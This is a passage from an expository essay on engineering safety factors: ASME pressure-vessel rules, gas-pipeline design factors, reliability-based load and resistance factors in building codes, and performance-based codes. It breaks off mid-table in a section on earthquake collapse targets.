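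The 2007 edition also changed the theory designers use to predict yielding in detailed vessel analysis, from Tresca's to von Mises's. Tresca's theory was simple to apply but slightly pessimistic, and von Mises's agrees better with experiments. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition of the ASME Boiler* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022), puts the greatest difference between their predictions at about 15%. Some of the old reserve came from Tresca's pessimism rather than the published factor, so the change of theory removed that part without changing the factor.

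J. Robert Sims, an engineer at the consultancy Becht, sees the whole series of reductions as a response to falling uncertainty about materials and analysis. Sims (2016), in *Comments on the Argonne Report on HPHT Equipment Design*, adds that older methods needed a larger factor because they were less accurate. This explanation fits the 1968 and 1999 changes well but the 1943 change badly, and Europe's example probably also influenced the 2007 change. Sims writes that European makers' success with lower factors was the main basis for the present factor of 1.8 in Division 3, ASME's rules for vessels at very high pressure.

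### One vessel under five rules

Suppose a maker needs a cylindrical vessel with an inside radius of 30 inches for a pressure of 300 psi. The steel has a tensile strength of 70,000 psi and a yield strength of 38,000 psi. Division 1 gives the wall thickness as

*t* = *PR*/(*S* − 0.6*P*)

where *P* is the pressure, *R* the inside radius and *S* the allowable stress. The term 0.6*P* is a small correction for the thickness of the wall. The formula assumes perfect joints, meaning that the welds are as strong as the plate.

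At a factor of 5, *S* is 70,000 divided by 5, or 14,000 psi. The thickness is 300 × 30 divided by 14,000 − 180, which is 0.65 inches. The other rows of the table follow in the same way. (Division 2 has its own formula, but the results agree to two decimal places.)

| Rules | Required factor on tensile strength | Allowable stress | Wall thickness | Actual factor on tensile strength | Actual factor on yield strength |
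|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section VIII before 1951 | 5 | 14,000 psi | 0.65 in | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Division 1, 1951–1999 | 4 | 17,500 psi | 0.52 in | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Division 1 since 1999 | 3.5 | 20,000 psi | 0.45 in | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Division 2, 1968–2007 | 3 | 23,300 psi | 0.39 in | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Division 2 since 2007 | 2.4 | 25,300 psi | 0.36 in | 2.8 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the actual factor on tensile strength is higher than 2.4 because yield strength limits the stress. Dividing the tensile strength by 2.4 would allow a stress of 29,200 psi and a wall of 0.31 inches. But Division 2 also limits the stress to the yield strength divided by 1.5, which is 25,300 psi, and the designer has to use the lower figure. For this steel, the 20% reduction in the published factor, from 3 to 2.4, thins the wall by only about 8%.

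The yield limit governs when a steel's yield strength is less than 62.5% of its tensile strength, since 1.5 divided by 2.4 is 0.625. The steel in this example is at 54%, so the yield limit governs. A high-strength steel that yields at 100,000 psi and breaks at 115,000 psi is at 87%, so the factor of 2.4 governs instead, and the allowable stress rises by the full 25%.

The condition of the welds can matter as much as the factor. If the maker does not X-ray the main seam, Division 1 multiplies the allowable stress by 0.7 for a good double-sided weld. At the current factor of 3.5, that reduces the allowable stress from 20,000 psi to 14,000, so the wall must again be 0.65 inches thick, the same as under the old factor of 5 with perfect joints.

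### How much reserve a vessel really has

The actual factors in the table are based on the steel's specified strength, so a finished vessel may burst at a different multiple of its working pressure. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of Kansas burst vessels made from three steels under the Division 2 rules of the time, which required a factor of 3. Lower and colleagues quote calculated margins for these vessels of about 2.8 for a stainless steel and 3.2 for a high-strength steel.

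The two steels differ in strain hardening, the way a metal becomes stronger as it stretches. Stainless steel hardens a great deal, but it also stretches a long way before it breaks, so the vessel swells and its wall gets thinner, and both effects raise the stress. The high-strength steel hardens less and swells less. Tensile strength alone does not capture this difference, because it is measured on a bar, which does not swell as a cylinder does.

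The Kansas figures apply to vessels without sharp notches, and the researchers calculated them from each steel's required minimum strength. The figures suggest that the old factor of 3 roughly described the margin against bursting, but they predate the factor of 2.4 and so do not test vessels made under the present rules.

ASME's rules contain no method for calculating a vessel's burst pressure and do not account for strain hardening. Lower and colleagues therefore call the bursting margin of a particular design "impossible to quantify" from those rules. They accept, however, that engineers can predict the burst pressure of a cylinder or sphere reasonably well if they know how the metal hardens.

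HSE considers a simpler estimate good enough for most purposes. It assumes that a cylinder bursts when its hoop stress reaches the tensile strength:

burst pressure = 2 × tensile strength × thickness/outer diameter

For the 0.36-inch vessel above, this gives about 825 psi, or 2.75 times the working pressure. The real figure could be higher, because steel is often stronger than its specification requires. HSE describes an experiment in which the propane tanks' plate was 27% stronger than the minimum. A similar surplus here would raise the estimate to about 3.5 times the working pressure. Corrosion or a cracked weld would lower the real figure.

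Vessels that burst in accidents have failed at widely varying multiples of their design pressure. At the Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 1987, a separator designed for 10.7 bar (one bar is about 14.5 psi) burst at about 50 bar, nearly five times its design pressure. A carbon dioxide tank at Worms in Germany failed the next year at an estimated 1.75 to 2.5 times its design pressure. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns that the highest pressure reached in an accident may exceed the pressure needed to burst the vessel, especially if the pressure rose quickly.

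Lowering the factor can also make other safety rules out of date. The American Petroleum Institute's method for deciding how often to inspect equipment assumes that an undamaged vessel is certain to burst at four times its maximum working pressure. HSE questions using this figure for every vessel, because those made to the European rules or to Division 2 may burst at a much lower multiple. An inspector who relies on it could overestimate these vessels' reserve by more than half.

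Engineers still disagree about how low the factor can safely go. In a report on equipment for high-pressure oil wells, a team at Argonne National Laboratory objected to the Division 3 factor of 1.8, partly because test pieces had burst at pressures 7% below the calculated ones. Sims replied that a 7% difference is normal and that the factor exists to absorb such errors. If all vessels burst at 7% below the calculated pressure, a factor of 1.8 would in effect be about 1.67, which is still a substantial reserve. The Argonne team also worried that the error might be larger for complicated shapes. Sims thought the opposite, because Division 3 requires a separate check on local stretching. Tests on simple pieces cannot settle that question.

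Sims also argued that a larger factor could make this equipment weaker. Makers harden thick steel forgings by heating them and cooling them quickly, but the centre of a very thick piece cools too slowly to become strong and tough. The failures that matter most at high pressure are cracks rather than simple bursting, so a thicker wall with a poor centre may be worse than a thinner one. This argument applies to heavy forgings, not to half-inch plate, but it means that adding metal is not always the cautious choice.

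### Old vessels in Indiana

When ASME lowered the factor to 3.5, owners of existing vessels had a reason to ask for the lower factor too. The example vessel, made at a factor of 4, has a wall 0.52 inches thick. At a factor of 3.5, the same wall could be rated for about 343 psi instead of 300. The owner could also keep the pressure at 300 psi and argue that the vessel would still comply after losing 0.07 inches to rust.

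Indiana's regulators refused to allow this. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board's *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations* bars owners from using a higher stress than the code allowed for that material when the vessel was made. The board feared a large number of requests to raise pressures or temperatures, or to accept thinned walls, with nothing to support them except the new stress values. It unanimously confirmed the policy in March 2007. (The board gives the increase in allowable stress as about 12.5%. That is how much the factor fell, and the stress rose by about 14%.)

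ASME justified 3.5 by improvements in steel, welding and inspection. A vessel from 1960 lacks most of them, so Indiana has a reason to hold it to a lower pressure than a new vessel with equally thick walls of the same grade of steel. The policy is harder to defend for a vessel from 1998, which probably differs little from one made in 2000. A regulator could inspect each old vessel and decide which ones qualify for the new factor, but Indiana's rule takes much less work to apply.

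### Gas pipelines near houses

For American gas pipelines, by contrast, Part 192 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits the stress in a steel pipe to a fraction of its yield strength, called the design factor, which falls as more people live nearby. To classify a pipeline by nearby population, the operator counts the buildings within 220 yards on either side of it, along a continuous mile of its length.

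The table shows the wall thickness required for a gas pipe with an outside diameter of 30 inches and a pressure of 1,000 psi. The steel yields at 52,000 psi, and the calculation assumes sound seams and normal temperatures. The thickness is the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the product of the yield strength and the design factor.

| Class | Surroundings | Design factor | Equivalent safety factor on yield | Wall thickness |
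|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 or fewer buildings for people | 0.72 | 1.4 | 0.40 in |
| 2 | 11 to 45 buildings | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.48 in |
| 3 | 46 or more buildings, or a busy gathering place close by | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.58 in |
| 4 | Mostly buildings of four or more storeys | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.72 in |

The steel and the gas are the same in all four rows, so uncertainty about the pipe's strength cannot explain the difference. A rupture in a city would kill more people than one in open country. Cities also have more building work, and excavators can seriously damage a pipe. The design factor therefore reflects the harm an accident would do and, to some extent, its likelihood, whereas ASME's factors for reactors and heating boilers depended mainly on how closely engineers had checked the vessel.

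The required factor can also rise after the pipe is in the ground. If a town grows around a Class 1 pipeline, the operator may have to lower the pressure or replace the pipe, unless tests or other measures that the rules accept justify leaving both unchanged. An Indiana vessel, by contrast, keeps the allowable stress that applied when it was built.

### Failure rates since 1999

There seems to be no good published comparison of pressure vessels made before and after 1999, when ASME reduced the factor to 3.5. It is therefore unclear whether failures became more common, as might be expected if the reduction was a mistake. The bulletin behind the change reviewed earlier failures and burst tests, but that evidence could only help predict how vessels built to the lower factor would perform.

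The failure rates that HSE has collected are too old and too varied to show whether the new factor changed how often vessels fail. HSE's guidance puts catastrophic failures at 2 to 6 per million vessels a year, based on sources from 1972 to 1996. The American Petroleum Institute uses a rate of 0.6 per million. One large survey, published in 1997, followed about 360,000 vessels for five years and found four catastrophic failures, or about 2 per million a year. In that survey, failures of all kinds were about ten times as common in steam vessels as in compressed-air tanks, so a change in the mix of vessels could hide any effect of the new factor.

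Failures are also too rare for a small study to show whether the lower factor made them more common. Suppose investigators followed 100,000 new vessels for ten years, and the old rate was 4 catastrophic failures per million vessels a year. They would expect four failures at the old rate and six if the lower factor had raised it by half. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

Most failures have causes other than simple overpressure. An earlier survey, mainly of steam vessels, covered 310,000 vessel-years and recorded 46 leaks and bursts. Metal fatigue caused nine, defects in the material or construction another nine, and overload only five, but those five included the only two catastrophic failures. The tensile factor may therefore have little effect on the total number of failures and still matter for the worst ones.

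A fair comparison would need vessels of similar age and use, with records of the rules each maker followed. Vessels made since 1999 have had less time to rust or crack than older ones, so a low failure rate among them would be weak evidence that a factor of 3.5 is enough.

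## From one allowable stress to load and resistance factors in building codes

Building codes also began with a single safety factor, but in the 1980s American engineers split it into several. A pressure vessel's main load is its internal pressure, which a safety valve limits, while a building has to carry its own weight, its occupants, snow, wind and sometimes earthquakes. Engineers can predict the weight of a concrete floor closely but the worst storm in fifty years only roughly, so a single factor that suits one load is too large or too small for another.

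### How the steel factor settled near 1.67

The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) published its first rules for steel buildings, nine pages long, in 1923. Until then, designers had worked from many conflicting manuals. AISC counted 28 different formulas for columns alone, as the engineer Theodore Galambos recounted in a lecture for AISC (2016).

AISC limited the bending stress in a beam to 18,000 psi. Its safety factor compares this stress with the steel's yield strength, whereas ASME's main factor for vessels uses tensile strength, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Galambos, in *History of Steel Beam Design*, a paper from 1977, traces the factor back to 1890:

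| Rule or handbook | Yield strength | Allowable bending stress | Factor on yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du Bois, 1890 | 28,600 psi | 14,300 psi | 2.00 |
| Ketchum, 1918 | 27,500 psi | 16,000 psi | 1.72 |
| AISC, 1923 | 33,000 psi | 18,000 psi | 1.83 |
| AISC, 1936 | 33,000 psi | 20,000 psi | 1.65 |
| AISC, 1963 | 36,000 psi | 21,600 psi | 1.67 |

The 1923 factor may have been lower than 1.83. Galambos assumed a yield strength of 33,000 psi for the 1923 steel in his paper but gave 30,000 psi in his later lecture, which would make the factor 1.67. If the lecture is right, AISC hardly changed the factor in 1936 and raised the allowable stress because the steel had become stronger.

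Nobody had calculated how often a beam with a factor of 1.67, or 5/3, would fail. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective by Bruce Ellingwood, calls the factor a "value judgment" based on the rule writers' experience. According to Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, the British factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0 until 1939, when the standards body lowered it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension to save scarce steel during the war. The lower factors seemed reasonable afterwards, and Britain settled on 1.7 for both.

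Lower safety factors account for little of the steel that American designers saved between the 1920s and the 1970s. Galambos designed a two-span beam under the 1923 rules and again under the 1976 rules, and the later design needed about half as much steel. Lowering the safety factor from 1.83 to 1.67 reduces the steel needed by only about 9%. Most of the saving came from better theories of buckling, a wider choice of rolled shapes, and rules that let designers count on some yielding before a beam fails.

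### Where a single factor goes wrong

Under the allowable-stress rules, a designer added up the expected loads and checked that the resulting stress stayed below the limit. The rules treated all loads alike, except that AISC allowed a third more stress if the total included wind, because the strongest wind rarely arrives when the floors are fullest. This reduced the safety factor for a steel beam from 1.67 to 1.25.

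In a 1980 report, the National Bureau of Standards, a federal research agency, described two weaknesses of this method. The first is that the same safety factor protects a light roof less than a heavy one against extra snow. Suppose two roofs are designed for the same amount of snow, which makes up 20% of the design load on a heavy concrete roof and 80% on a light roof, with the rest being the roof's own weight. If twice the expected snow falls, the total load rises by 20% on the heavy roof and by 80% on the light one. With a factor of 1.67, the heavy roof holds and the light one fails.

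The second weakness appears when one load counteracts another, as when a structure's weight keeps the wind from tipping it over. In the Bureau's example, the weight compresses one side of a structure with a stress of 400 psi and the wind pulls the same side apart with 500 psi, leaving a net pull of 100 psi. The material can resist a pull of 200 psi, so the structure seems to have a safety factor of 2. But if the wind stress rises by only 20%, to 600 psi, the net pull reaches 200 psi and the material cracks. Some engineers blamed this kind of calculation for the collapse of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England in 1965.

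### Freudenthal's objection

During the Second World War, aircraft designers came to treat loads and material strengths as random quantities. Soon afterwards, professional societies in Britain and the United States each set up a committee on structural safety, and both committees included someone with a background in aircraft design. The British committee reported in 1955 and the American one in 1956. According to Galambos's 1972 introduction to the subject, *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings*, many engineers came to regard the American committee's paper by Alfred Freudenthal as the basic work on designing with probabilities.

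Freudenthal (1956) proposed calculating safety factors from the expected variation in loads and strengths and from the costs involved. In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962), he argued more radically that a single safety factor, such as 2, can at most describe the middle of a range of factors and has no other engineering significance. If a builder puts up a thousand floors from the same drawings, each will have a slightly different strength and meet a different highest load during its life, so dividing strength by load gives a thousand safety factors. Two sets of floors can have the same average factor even if many more floors in one set are loaded beyond their strength.

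Freudenthal wanted to replace the safety factor with the probability of failure over the structure's intended life. He thought designing for an infinite life was as unrealistic as designing for no chance of failure. Freudenthal, Garretts and Shinozuka later worked out how this probability relates to the conventional safety factor.

Galambos agreed about the fault but thought purely probabilistic design was unachievable. Engineers could measure only part of the uncertainty, whereas a traditional factor implies that they can measure none of it and a failure probability implies that they can measure all of it. They could collect data on the strength of steel or the weight of office furniture, but would perhaps never have good data on construction mistakes. He favoured a compromise in which designers would still multiply by factors, and specialists would use probability theory to help choose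 them.

### The reliability index

The specialists needed a measure that took account of scatter as well as averages, and they found it in the reliability index. If both strength and load follow lognormal distributions, which are bell curves when plotted on a logarithmic scale, the index is approximately

β = ln(*R*/*Q*) / √(VR² + VQ²)

Here *R* is the average strength, *Q* is the average load, and VR and VQ are their relative scatters, each calculated as the standard deviation divided by the average. A relative scatter of 0.10 means typical deviations are about 10% of the average. The top of the formula measures the distance between average strength and average load, and the bottom measures their combined scatter.

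Suppose a beam is on average twice as strong as its load requires. If VR is 0.13 and VQ is 0.10, the combined scatter is √(0.0169 + 0.0100), or 0.164. The index is the natural logarithm of 2, 0.693, divided by 0.164, or about 4.2. If the load is less predictable and VQ is 0.25, the combined scatter rises to 0.282 and the index falls to about 2.5.

| Average strength divided by average load | Scatter of strength | Scatter of load | Reliability index | Calculated chance of failure |
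|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 4.2 | About 1 in 84,000 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 2.5 | About 7 in 1,000 |

The two beams have the same ratio of strength to load, but the second is almost 600 times as likely to fail. To make it as reliable as the first, its designer would have to raise the ratio from 2 to about 3.3.

These scatters are realistic for a steel beam. The Bureau's figure of 0.13 for strength combines three sources of variation. The strength of tested beams varied by 0.06 around the theory's predictions, the yield strength of the steel by 0.10, and the dimensions of the finished beam by 0.05. Independent scatters combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and √(0.0036 + 0.0100 + 0.0025) is about 0.13. The average beam was also 7% stronger than its nominal strength, mainly because mills supply steel stronger than the specified minimum.

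The Bureau used a scatter of 0.10 for the dead load, which is the building's own weight. The live load is the weight of people, furniture and other movable contents, and its highest value in 50 years had a scatter of 0.25. The scatter was 0.37 for the strongest wind and more than 1 for earthquakes.

### Calibrating the new factors

The index let engineers compare designs, but they still had to decide how high it should be. Galambos looked to existing buildings for the answer. AISC's rules had been in use for half a century without serious and consistent complaints, so he inferred that the chance of failure under them was at least acceptable, although nobody knew what it was.

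C. Allin Cornell had already proposed a probability-based building code in 1969. He used a simpler index, the difference between average strength and average load, divided by their combined standard deviation. In 1978 Mayasandra Ravindra and Galambos used the logarithmic version in a proposal for steel buildings. They aimed to make connections about 300 times less likely to fail than beams and columns, because a stronger connection costs little and a broken one can do great damage.

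If the steel, concrete and timber industries had each calculated their own load factors, engineers would have multiplied the same snow load by different factors on different parts of one roof. To prevent this, Ellingwood brought Galambos, Cornell and the Canadian engineer James MacGregor to the Bureau in the summer of 1979 to work out one set of load factors for all materials. The Bureau published their results the next year as Special Publication 577.

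They first calculated the index for structures that met the existing codes and found that it varied far more than anyone would have chosen deliberately. Typical beams had an index of 2.5 to 3.1 under dead load combined with live or snow load. Some steel members in tension had only 1.5, while a brick wall built under inspection had 7.4. The same wall built without inspection had 4.7, because the quality of the work was lower and varied more.

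They then chose targets close to the common values:

| Loads | Typical index in existing beams | Target index | Corresponding chance of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead load with live load or snow | 2.5 to 3.1 | 3.0 | About 1 in 700 |
| Dead and live load with wind | About 2 where wind dominates, higher elsewhere | 2.5 | About 6 in 1,000 |
| Dead and live load with earthquake | 1.5 in Los Angeles, 2.0 in Boston | 1.75 | About 4 in 100 |

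A 4% chance of failure here means a 4% chance that one member reaches its calculated limit, and the building may well stay up if that happens. The members of a real frame share loads, and walls and cladding help to resist wind, though the analysis left out their contribution. The Bureau's team could not say whether wind and earthquake design was really less safe or only appeared so in the calculation. It kept the lower targets because buildings did not seem to be having problems, and left the wider question to the profession.

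To obtain the load factors, the team calculated how strong a member would need to be to reach the target at each ratio of live to dead load. No fixed pair of factors could match all these strengths, so the team looked for the pair with the smallest squared errors, giving more weight to common cases. For steel, a live load of twice the dead load got 35% of the total weight, and a live load of five times the dead load got only 3%. These weights were estimates based on little data.

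The statistics favoured a factor of about 1.1 for dead load. The team doubted that engineers would accept such a low figure and fixed it at 1.2. A live-load factor of either 1.6 or 1.7 would then have worked, and it chose 1.6 to leave more freedom to the committees that wrote the rules for each material. The result for an ordinary floor was

1.2*D* + 1.6*L* ≤ φ*R*

where *D* is the dead load, *L* the live load, *R* now the member's nominal strength and φ the resistance factor, a number below 1 that allows for weak material and imperfect theory. A second check, 1.4*D*, governs when there is almost no live load.

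Other combinations replaced the old concession for wind. One multiplies the wind load by 1.3 but the live load by only 0.5, because a floor usually carries much less than its maximum during the worst storm. Another, for wind that acts against a building's weight, reduces the weight to 0.9*D* and raises the wind load to 1.3*W*. In the Bureau's earlier example, this gives 360 psi of compression and 650 psi of tension. The net tension of 290 psi exceeds the material's strength of 200 psi, so a design that passed under the old rule fails under the new one.

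The factors entered the national load standard in 1982, and AISC published its load and resistance factor design (LRFD) rules for steel in 1986. Designers multiply by the published factors and don't have to calculate any probabilities, because the committees that chose the factors handled the statistics.

### The same steel beam under both methods

AISC set the resistance factor for bending in steel beams at 0.90. Dividing both sides of the formula by this number gives the nominal strength that a beam needs:

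*R* = (1.2*D* + 1.6*L*)/0.9

If the live load is three times the dead load *D*, the required strength is (1.2 + 4.8)*D*/0.9, or 6.67*D*. The total load is 4*D*, so the overall factor is 6.67 divided by 4, or 1.67. At this ratio of live to dead load, the new method requires exactly the same strength as a single factor of 5/3.

The methods differ at other ratios. The table assumes that both methods use the same nominal strength for a given beam. The last two columns apply the lognormal formula to the Bureau's averages and scatters, assuming that the average highest live load in 50 years equals the load in the code.

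| Live load | Overall factor under LRFD | Change in required strength | Index with a single factor of 1.67 | Index under LRFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*D* | 1.48 | 11% lower | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 1*D* | 1.56 | 7% lower | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 3*D* | 1.67 | None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5*D* | 1.70 | 2% higher | 2.3 | 2.4 |

With a single factor, the reliability index falls by almost a full point as the unpredictable live load makes up more of the total, whereas under LRFD it hardly changes. LRFD evens out reliability mostly by lowering it for beams that carry mainly dead load, since it makes beams with a high live load only slightly stronger. Heavy floors therefore need less steel, but their beams have less reserve strength than before.

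The index under LRFD is also well below 3.0, the Bureau's target for this combination. The Bureau calculated by optimisation that steel beams would need a resistance factor of 0.78 to reach 3.0. At a live load of 3*D*, that would have raised the overall factor to 1.92 and required beams about 15% stronger than before. The Bureau let each material's committee choose its resistance factor, and AISC chose 0.90, which kept the overall factor at its earlier value of 1.67.

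AISC kept the old method and issued new allowable-stress rules in 1989. The essentials of those rules date from the 1961 edition, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2014). AISC later combined both methods in one specification. An engineer now calculates a single nominal strength for each failure mode, then either multiplies it by a resistance factor or divides it by a safety factor. For a beam in bending, the resistance factor is 0.90 and the safety factor is 1.67.

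### Old judgement in the new targets

Freudenthal wanted the chance of failure to replace the safety factor as the measure of safety. The engineers who calibrated the new codes calculated that chance for existing designs and adopted roughly the same level as their target. If the old factor of 1.67 was needlessly high or slightly too low, the new factors probably err in the same direction. Calibration removed many inconsistencies in safety between beams but did not independently test whether the overall level was right.

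The Bureau's team accepted this openly. It expected the new rules to produce much the same buildings overall, because engineers change codes cautiously. The team had good reason to rely on existing practice, since millions of buildings had stood for decades under the old rules, which was much stronger evidence about safety than any calculation available in 1980. But the absence of complaints shows only that failures were rare enough to tolerate, not how much smaller the safety factor could have been.

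*Safety philosophy of Eurocodes* (Calgaro, 2011) reports that choosing the target by simple economic optimisation, which compares the cost of extra material with the cost of failures, has often produced safety factors too low for people to accept. Jean-Armand Calgaro, who chaired the committee for the Eurocodes, the common European rules for structures, regards the level of safety as partly a political choice. Comparisons with other risks do not settle it either, because people tolerate far more deaths on the roads than they would from collapsing buildings.

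Calibration also depends on a long record of accepted designs. The NIST retrospective observes that setting factors by experience works well while a technology is stable or changes slowly. A calibrated code can extend that experience to a new combination of familiar loads, but it helps much less with a new kind of structure or with AI models, which have no such record.

### Targets in current codes

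The American load standard, ASCE 7-22, now states its reliability targets explicitly. For an ordinary building, the target index over 50 years is 3.0 if a failure would be gradual and local. If the failure would be sudden and likely to spread, the target is 4.0, or 4.5 for essential buildings such as hospitals. Earthquakes have separate targets. The standard thus requires more reliability where failure would do more harm, as the gas-pipeline rules do, whereas the single steel factor was the same for a beam whose loss would bring down a building and one whose loss would damage a single room.

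The European standard EN 1990 sets a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, or a failure chance of about 7 in 100,000. The target is 3.3 for farm buildings that people rarely enter and 4.3 for buildings such as concert halls. European codes use partial factors, which work much like American load and resistance factors, except that the designer usually reduces the strength of each material before calculating the strength of the member. An early European model code, for example, divided the strength of concrete by 1.5 and that of reinforcing steel by 1.15, because steel is more uniform.

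On paper, an ordinary European building is almost 20 times less likely to fail than an American one, whose index of 3.0 means a failure probability of about 1 in 700. This doesn't show that the European building is really 20 times safer, because the two codes rest on different assumptions about loads, strengths and what counts as failure. Calgaro warns that a calculated probability varies considerably with the data and assumptions behind it, so there is no universal measure of safety.

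### How much the calculated chances mean

A calculated failure chance of 1 in 84,000 depends on the extreme ends, or tails, of the distributions, where there are almost no measurements. The first beam in the earlier example had an index of 4.2, assuming lognormal distributions. With the same averages and scatters but ordinary bell curves, the index is 3.6 and the chance of failure is about 1 in 6,000, which is 14 times higher. Engineers would have to test a great many beams to find out which curve is right.

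The Bureau's team sometimes had to choose a distribution by physical reasoning or intuition, and it called the resulting probabilities "notional", meaning that engineers should use them only to compare designs. It argued that much of the error cancels in the comparison because the same assumptions go into both the old and new designs.

A calculation for the steel beam shows how well this can work. Suppose the target is the reliability index that the old factor of 1.67 gives when live load is three times dead load. When live load is half the dead load, a beam needs an overall factor of 1.46 to match that index with lognormal distributions, and 1.55 with normal distributions. The choice of distribution changes the required strength by only about 6%, though it can change a calculated chance of failure many times over. The defence is weaker when engineers calibrate on one kind of structure and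 apply the result to another, because the errors may differ.

Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, also defends the probabilities, treating them as degrees of belief rather than predictions of how many buildings will fail. An engineer can then combine measured scatter with doubts about the theory, and revise the result after an inspection. Ang and Cornell (1974) had already shown how to add such doubts to the relative scatter. If measurements give a relative scatter of 0.10 and an engineer thinks the theory may be off by another 0.10, the total is √(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.14. The second figure is often a professional guess, and including it in the calculation makes it explicit but doesn't improve its accuracy.

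### Human error

Calgaro says human error, combined with poor supervision, is the most frequent cause of failures during construction. He estimates that about one bridge a week fails or collapses worldwide while being built. The partial factors cover what he calls small errors, such as a beam slightly out of place, but he sees no clear boundary between these and gross errors such as the misuse of advanced software. Statistics on steel strength do not account for a designer leaving out a load.

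Calibrating new factors to past practice partly protects against human error. People made mistakes under the old codes too, and most buildings stood anyway, so factors that reproduce the old level of strength also keep whatever margin made up for those mistakes. Nobody has measured that margin, so a committee that lowers a factor because steel has become more uniform may remove strength that was protecting against errors on the building site.

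Vrouwenvelder notes that engineers still rely on quality assurance and robustness alongside the probability calculations. A robust structure can lose one part without collapsing. Calgaro gives the opposite example of a building whose stability depends on a single cantilever. Making the cantilever very strong gives it a high reliability index, but the building still falls if the cantilever fails for a reason nobody foresaw.

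### Hidden safety

Codes also contain reserves outside their published factors. A code may keep calculations simple by using a load model that overstates the wind on most buildings or the traffic on most bridges. Teichgräber calls such reserves "hidden safety" and studied them in the Eurocode wind and traffic models. The change from Tresca's theory to von Mises's in pressure-vessel design removed a similar reserve.

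A designer who follows the code can lose this hidden safety, and make a beam less safe, by replacing the simple model with a more accurate one and keeping the same factors. Suppose the simple model overstates the average load by 25%, and a beam designed with it is actually twice as strong as its average load. With an accurate model, the same factors produce a beam only 1.6 times as strong as its load. If VR is 0.13 and VQ is 0.25, the index falls from 2.5 to 1.7, and the calculated chance of failure rises from 7 in 1,000 to nearly 5 in 100.

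A better model can also reduce uncertainty, which raises the reliability index. If it cuts the scatter of the load from 0.25 to 0.15, the index recovers to about 2.4, almost its original value. Teichgräber proposes adjusting the partial factors whenever a more advanced model replaces a standard one, so that designers can save material without lowering the overall reliability.

He also points out that codes reach their target only on average. Individual structures may lie well above or below it, partly because designers usually check members one at a time without calculating how the whole structure would behave after one failed. More detailed factors could reduce this variation but would make the code harder to use.

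## Performance-based codes, which require a result and leave the means open

Unlike load and resistance factor design, which gives the designer factors to multiply by, a performance-based code sets a target and lets the designer choose how to meet it. For an office floor, it might require a chance of failure below 1 in 700 over 50 years. The designer could use steel beams, laminated bamboo or a material that no code has listed, as long as tests or calculations show the floor meets the target.

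Few codes state their targets that precisely. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of New Zealand's building law, defines a performance-based rule more loosely, as one that sets a mandatory goal instead of a prescriptive standard. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, New Zealand adopted such a code in the early 1990s, at about the same time as Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes. *Risk-informed performance-based approach to building regulation* (Meacham, 2010) reported that the idea had spread around the world.

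### What such a code needs

A performance-based code needs a stated objective, a measurable criterion, an accepted way of showing that a design meets it, and a reviewer who can judge the demonstration. The New Zealand rules on rain had all four on paper. The objective was to protect people from illness or injury caused by outside moisture. The criterion was that roofs and walls must keep out water that could cause "undue dampness, or damage to building elements", but the code gave no figure for how much dampness was undue. A builder could show compliance with an approved test or calculation, called a Verification Method. The reviewer was a local council or a private certifier, who had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds".

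The builder could also skip the demonstration by following the government's Acceptable Solutions, which were detailed instructions for ordinary construction. A council had to accept any building that followed them. Engineers call such instructions "deemed to satisfy" rules. They keep a prescriptive code available inside the performance-based one, so the builder of an ordinary house does not have to prove that its roof works. Any other design was an Alternative Solution, and its builder had to convince the reviewer with evidence, much as an AI developer would with a safety case.

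### Why engineers wanted them

New Zealand's building industry had complained about heavy-handed rules since the late 1970s, and the government hoped a performance-based code would encourage innovation. Prescriptive rules favour the materials their writers knew. French boiler makers had met the same problem in the 1860s, when the legal thickness formula did not allow thinner walls for stronger iron.

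A performance-based code also states explicitly what protection a building should provide. A hospital's managers cannot tell from a safety factor of 1.67 on a steel beam whether they could treat patients the day after an earthquake. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971 wrecked several hospitals in California, engineers concluded that some buildings should perform better than others. According to *FEMA P58* (Hamburger, Rojahn and colleagues, 2012), an American model code raised the design forces for important buildings in 1976, but engineers soon found that extra strength alone did not reliably improve performance. They needed to state what condition each building should be in after an earthquake of a given strength.

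ASCE 41, a standard from the American Society of Civil Engineers, defines the required result using three main performance levels. At Immediate Occupancy, people can go back inside right after the earthquake. At Life Safety, the building may be badly damaged, but its occupants should survive. At Collapse Prevention, the building is still standing but has little margin left against collapse. The owner and engineer pair each level with a strength of shaking, and might ask for Immediate Occupancy in a moderate earthquake and Collapse Prevention in a very rare one. The engineer then simulates the shaking on a computer model of the building and compares the force and distortion in each part with tables of acceptable values.

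The methods behind ASCE 41 were meant for checking old buildings, but engineers soon used them to design new ones, including very tall towers. Nobody had worked out how likely a building that passed was to perform as promised. Some engineers thought the method was conservative, while others feared lawsuits if a building performed worse than its stated level.

### Accepting a chance of collapse

The American load standard, ASCE 7, first put numbers on the intended risk of failure in earthquakes in its 2010 commentary. For an ordinary building, it accepts a 10% chance of collapse in the strongest shaking that it considers for the site. A target like this can be turned back into a factor. Engineers estimate the median collapse level, which is the shaking at which the building has an even chance of collapsing, and a scatter around it, which covers differences between earthquakes and doubts about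 the model. If the collapse level follows a lognormal distribution, a 10% chance of collapse requires

median collapse level / considered shaking = e^(1.28 × scatter)

The figure of 1.28 appears because 10% of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its average.

| Scatter | Required ratio of median collapse level to considered shaking |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 |
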